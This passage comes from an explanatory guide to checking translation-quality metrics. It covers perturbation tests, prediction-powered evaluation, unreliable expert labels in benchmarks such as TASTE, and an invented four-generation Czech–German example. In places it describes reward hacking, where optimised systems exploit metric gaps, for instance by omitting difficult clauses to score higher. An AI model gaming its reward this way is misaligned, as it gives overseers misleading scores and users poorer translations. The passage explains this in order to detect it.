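| Acceptable changes | −0.67 to −0.49 | −0.56 to −0.25 | −0.78 to −0.65 | −0.42 to −0.35 |

GEMBA-DA is an overall score produced by a GPT model, here without a reference translation. Quinjica and colleagues conclude that MetricX-24 is the most sensitive metric overall, but that no metric reliably detects wrong tenses or titles.

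They take a negative number to mean that the metric scored the damaged version higher, which is probably too harsh. Each metric's numbers average about zero, as they would if the standardisation had subtracted the metric's average fall. A negative number would then mean only that the score fell less than average, and the fairer comparison is with the acceptable changes in the last row.

On that reading, COMET hardly distinguishes a wrong title from a harmless change, and chrF misses wrong titles, tenses and pronouns. MetricX-24 clearly misses output in the wrong language. Optimised systems can exploit such a gap, as happened with the Icelandic translations that contained stray foreign words. The researchers count GEMBA-DA as failing on missing subjects, but it does seem to penalise them somewhat.

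The designer should repeat the test on outputs from each new generation. The metric may be becoming unreliable if a smaller share of damaged outputs lose points, or if errors lower scores no more than harmless changes do. With 100 pairs and a detection rate of 90%, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so small changes in the rate could be due to chance. The test misses errors nobody thought to include, so the designer should add any new kind of error that people find while reading outputs.

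### Count the human labels that a metric saves

Prediction-powered evaluation combines a metric's scores for many texts with human ratings for a few. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons between two translation systems:

estimated lead = λ × metric's lead on unrated texts + (human lead on rated texts − λ × metric's lead on rated texts)

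The weight λ sets how much the metric affects the estimate. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human ratings. Suppose people rate systems D and E on 100 texts, and E leads by an average of 2.0 points. On the metric, E leads by an average of 3.5 points on the same texts and 4.0 on another 900. With λ = 1.08, the estimate of E's lead is 2.0 + 1.08 × (4.0 − 3.5) = 2.54 points.

A constant bias in the metric cancels out. If it overrates E by 3 points on every text, both the 4.0 and the 3.5 include those 3 points. The rated texts must be a random sample, though, because the metric's bias may differ on unusually hard texts.

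The best λ depends on how the two systems' score differences vary from text to text:

λ = covariance of human and metric differences / [(1 + L/U) × variance of metric differences]

L is the number of rated texts and U is the number of unrated ones. In the example, suppose the standard deviation is 20 for the human differences and 10 for the metric differences, and the correlation r between them is 0.6. The covariance is 0.6 × 20 × 10 = 120, so λ is 120 / (1.11 × 100) = 1.08. The standard error of E's lead falls from 2.0 with human ratings alone to 1.64.

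The metric explains a share r² of the variance in the human differences. Unrated texts are easy to get, so a team can estimate that part almost exactly and needs human ratings only for the remaining 1 − r². With many unrated texts, the metric therefore reduces the number of human ratings needed by a share of about r². A comparison that needs 400 ratings without the metric needs about 256 if r is 0.6 and 364 if r is 0.3.

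A fall in this saving shows that the metric has become worse at predicting which of two current systems did better on each text. The saving is based on hundreds of texts rather than ten systems, so it can reveal a change that a system-level correlation would miss. Gao and colleagues average r² over all pairs of systems and call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio.

They tested the method on six datasets from the 2022 to 2024 WMT contests, with 11 to 17 systems each. They repeatedly drew samples in which 20 to 200 texts kept their human ratings and 800 did not. When they used only the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. With the correction, they did so close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

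Across the six datasets, their measure also found significant differences between 87% of the pairs of metrics, compared with 79% for system-level Pearson correlation and 70% for soft pairwise accuracy. This doesn't make it a better measure of agreement, because squaring r removes its sign, so a metric that ranks translations backwards can save as many labels as a good one. A constant bias also doesn't affect r. The designer should also check that λ is positive and that the metric's average lead, after rescaling, is similar to the human one.

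The saving can also fall without the metric getting worse, if the differences between outputs become smaller relative to the metric's errors, so the designer should look at the residuals in the top band before replacing the metric. With few ratings, chance makes the saving look too large. An unrelated metric would appear to save about 5% with 20 rated texts. For small samples, Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test, because the usual significance test can give too many false positives.

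### When the gold judgements fail

Most of these checks assume that the human ratings are right. Prediction-powered evaluation, for instance, gives an unbiased estimate of the raters' average judgment, including any mistakes they share. This is the hardest objection to the procedure, because people may be least reliable when rating very good outputs, which is where the designer most needs them.

Uncertain human labels can also hide a metric's faults. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared Claude 3 Sonnet with people who judged whether one sentence implied another. Five people labelled each pair.

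| Sentence pairs | Agreement among people | Agreement of Claude with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Claude looked as good as a person over all pairs but fell short on the pairs where people were certain. Part of this difference comes from how the pairs were chosen. Selecting pairs on which five people agree makes their agreement perfect, but a sixth person would not always match them. A designer should still follow Elangovan and colleagues' advice to report a metric's agreement separately for items with certain and uncertain labels, because a rise in uncertain labels can make a judge seem closer to human performance.

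Research proposals are even harder to judge than translations, because nobody yet knows which ideas will work. For their benchmark *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Researchers' preferences initially agreed 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards. Agreement was 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. The final benchmark also requires a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy on these pairs at 77%. A stricter comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gives 83%.

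This "accuracy" is agreement with another expert, not with the truth. If two experts are equally accurate and make independent errors, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would match the labels on only about 87% of pairs. If the experts share errors, their true accuracy could be much lower, and we couldn't detect this from the labels alone.

The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. These results don't prove that one model judges better than another, since a score on 92 pairs is uncertain by about 10 points either way. But the models do give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it, a factor the researchers had been told to ignore. On the 18 pairs where both proposals had the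 same question, removing it raised the models' accuracy by 17 points.

More expert labels would fix some of the problem. If each expert is right 87% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 95% of the time. More time per proposal might help too. The schedule allowed about ten minutes, including discussion, and a commenter on LessWrong objected that *TASTE* therefore didn't get a considered opinion from its raters.

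Whether more labels can resolve a disagreement depends on its cause. Baig and colleagues attributed about a third of the disagreements to misreading, confusing text or not knowing earlier work, which more careful review could correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, which later experiments could settle. But 21% came from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. Neither more labels nor later results would settle those, so the designer has to decide how the metric should weigh these factors.

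Later outcomes can test the experts as well as the metric. Baig and colleagues list studies that measured research judgement by citations, publication or experimental results instead of expert labels. These outcomes can show that a model judges research better than the experts do, which expert labels can't show because any disagreement with them counts as an error.

Outcomes have their own biases. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals based on the literature up to 2025 with papers that researchers published in 2026, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss. To check for this, experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, and those whose ideas matched no human paper did worst. This makes it less likely that the benchmark mostly penalises overlooked good ideas, although the check again relies on expert judgement.

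For translation, useful outcomes include how long an editor needs to correct a text and whether readers follow its instructions correctly. These results arrive too late to use for every release decision, so they are better for occasionally checking the human panel, especially when it disagrees with the held-out metric.

### Four generations of a translation system

Suppose a team builds four generations of its Czech–German system and uses a learned metric as the training reward from generation 3 onwards. For each generation, several people rate translations of 200 texts by the new system and its strongest rival. The held-out metric is the share of 2,000 comprehension questions that readers answer correctly from the new system's translations. The numbers are invented:

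| Measure | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned metric | 80 | 84 | 88 | 92 | None |
| Average human rating | 70 | 76 | 79 | 78 | Gen. 4 |
| Spread of the metric's residuals in the top band | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 9.0 | Gen. 3 |
| Correlation with human ratings, ten leading systems | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | None |
| Residual when predicted from other metrics (standard deviations) | +0.3 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +5.8 | Gen. 3 |
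| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 74% | 79% | 81% | 79% | Gen. 4 |
| Damaged translations that lose points | 94% | 93% | 91% | 78% | Gen. 4 |
| Human labels saved | 36% | 30% | 16% | 4% | Gen. 3 |

The correlation among the ten leaders falls by nearly half between generations 1 and 4, but the drop would not alert a designer because chance could explain it. The 95% interval is 0.47 to 0.96 in generation 1 and −0.25 to 0.84 in generation 4.

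In generation 3, the learned metric's score is 3.4 standard deviations above the prediction, and the metric saves about half as many human labels as in generation 2. A narrower range of quality could explain the smaller saving but not the larger residuals in the top band, so the metric itself has probably become less accurate. The system has still improved, according to both the raters and the comprehension test. The team can release generation 3 but should stop using the learned metric as a reward and read the translations with the largest residuals. If many of them leave out difficult clauses, the team should add clause omissions to the perturbation test.

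The team ignores these warnings and trains generation 4 on the same reward. The learned metric rises by another 4 points. Between the first two generations, a rise of that size came with a gain of 5 percentage points on the comprehension test. This time the test score falls by 2 points, so it is 7 points lower than the earlier pattern predicts, with a standard error of about 2. The average human rating falls too, by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −3 to +1. That interval rules out a rise like the earlier ones but doesn't prove that quality fell.

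The team should keep generation 3 in use and compare systems mainly by human ratings until it has a better metric. It can retrain the learned metric on ratings of recent translations, including those with missing clauses, but should set some of these ratings aside to test the new version. If it starts using the comprehension test to choose among repaired systems, it will also need another held-out metric.

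If the raters had preferred generation 4 but readers had understood it less well, the team could not have assumed that either result was right. It should then have asked more experts to compare the translations with the Czech originals, and checked whether the raters had rewarded fluent German that left out part of the meaning.
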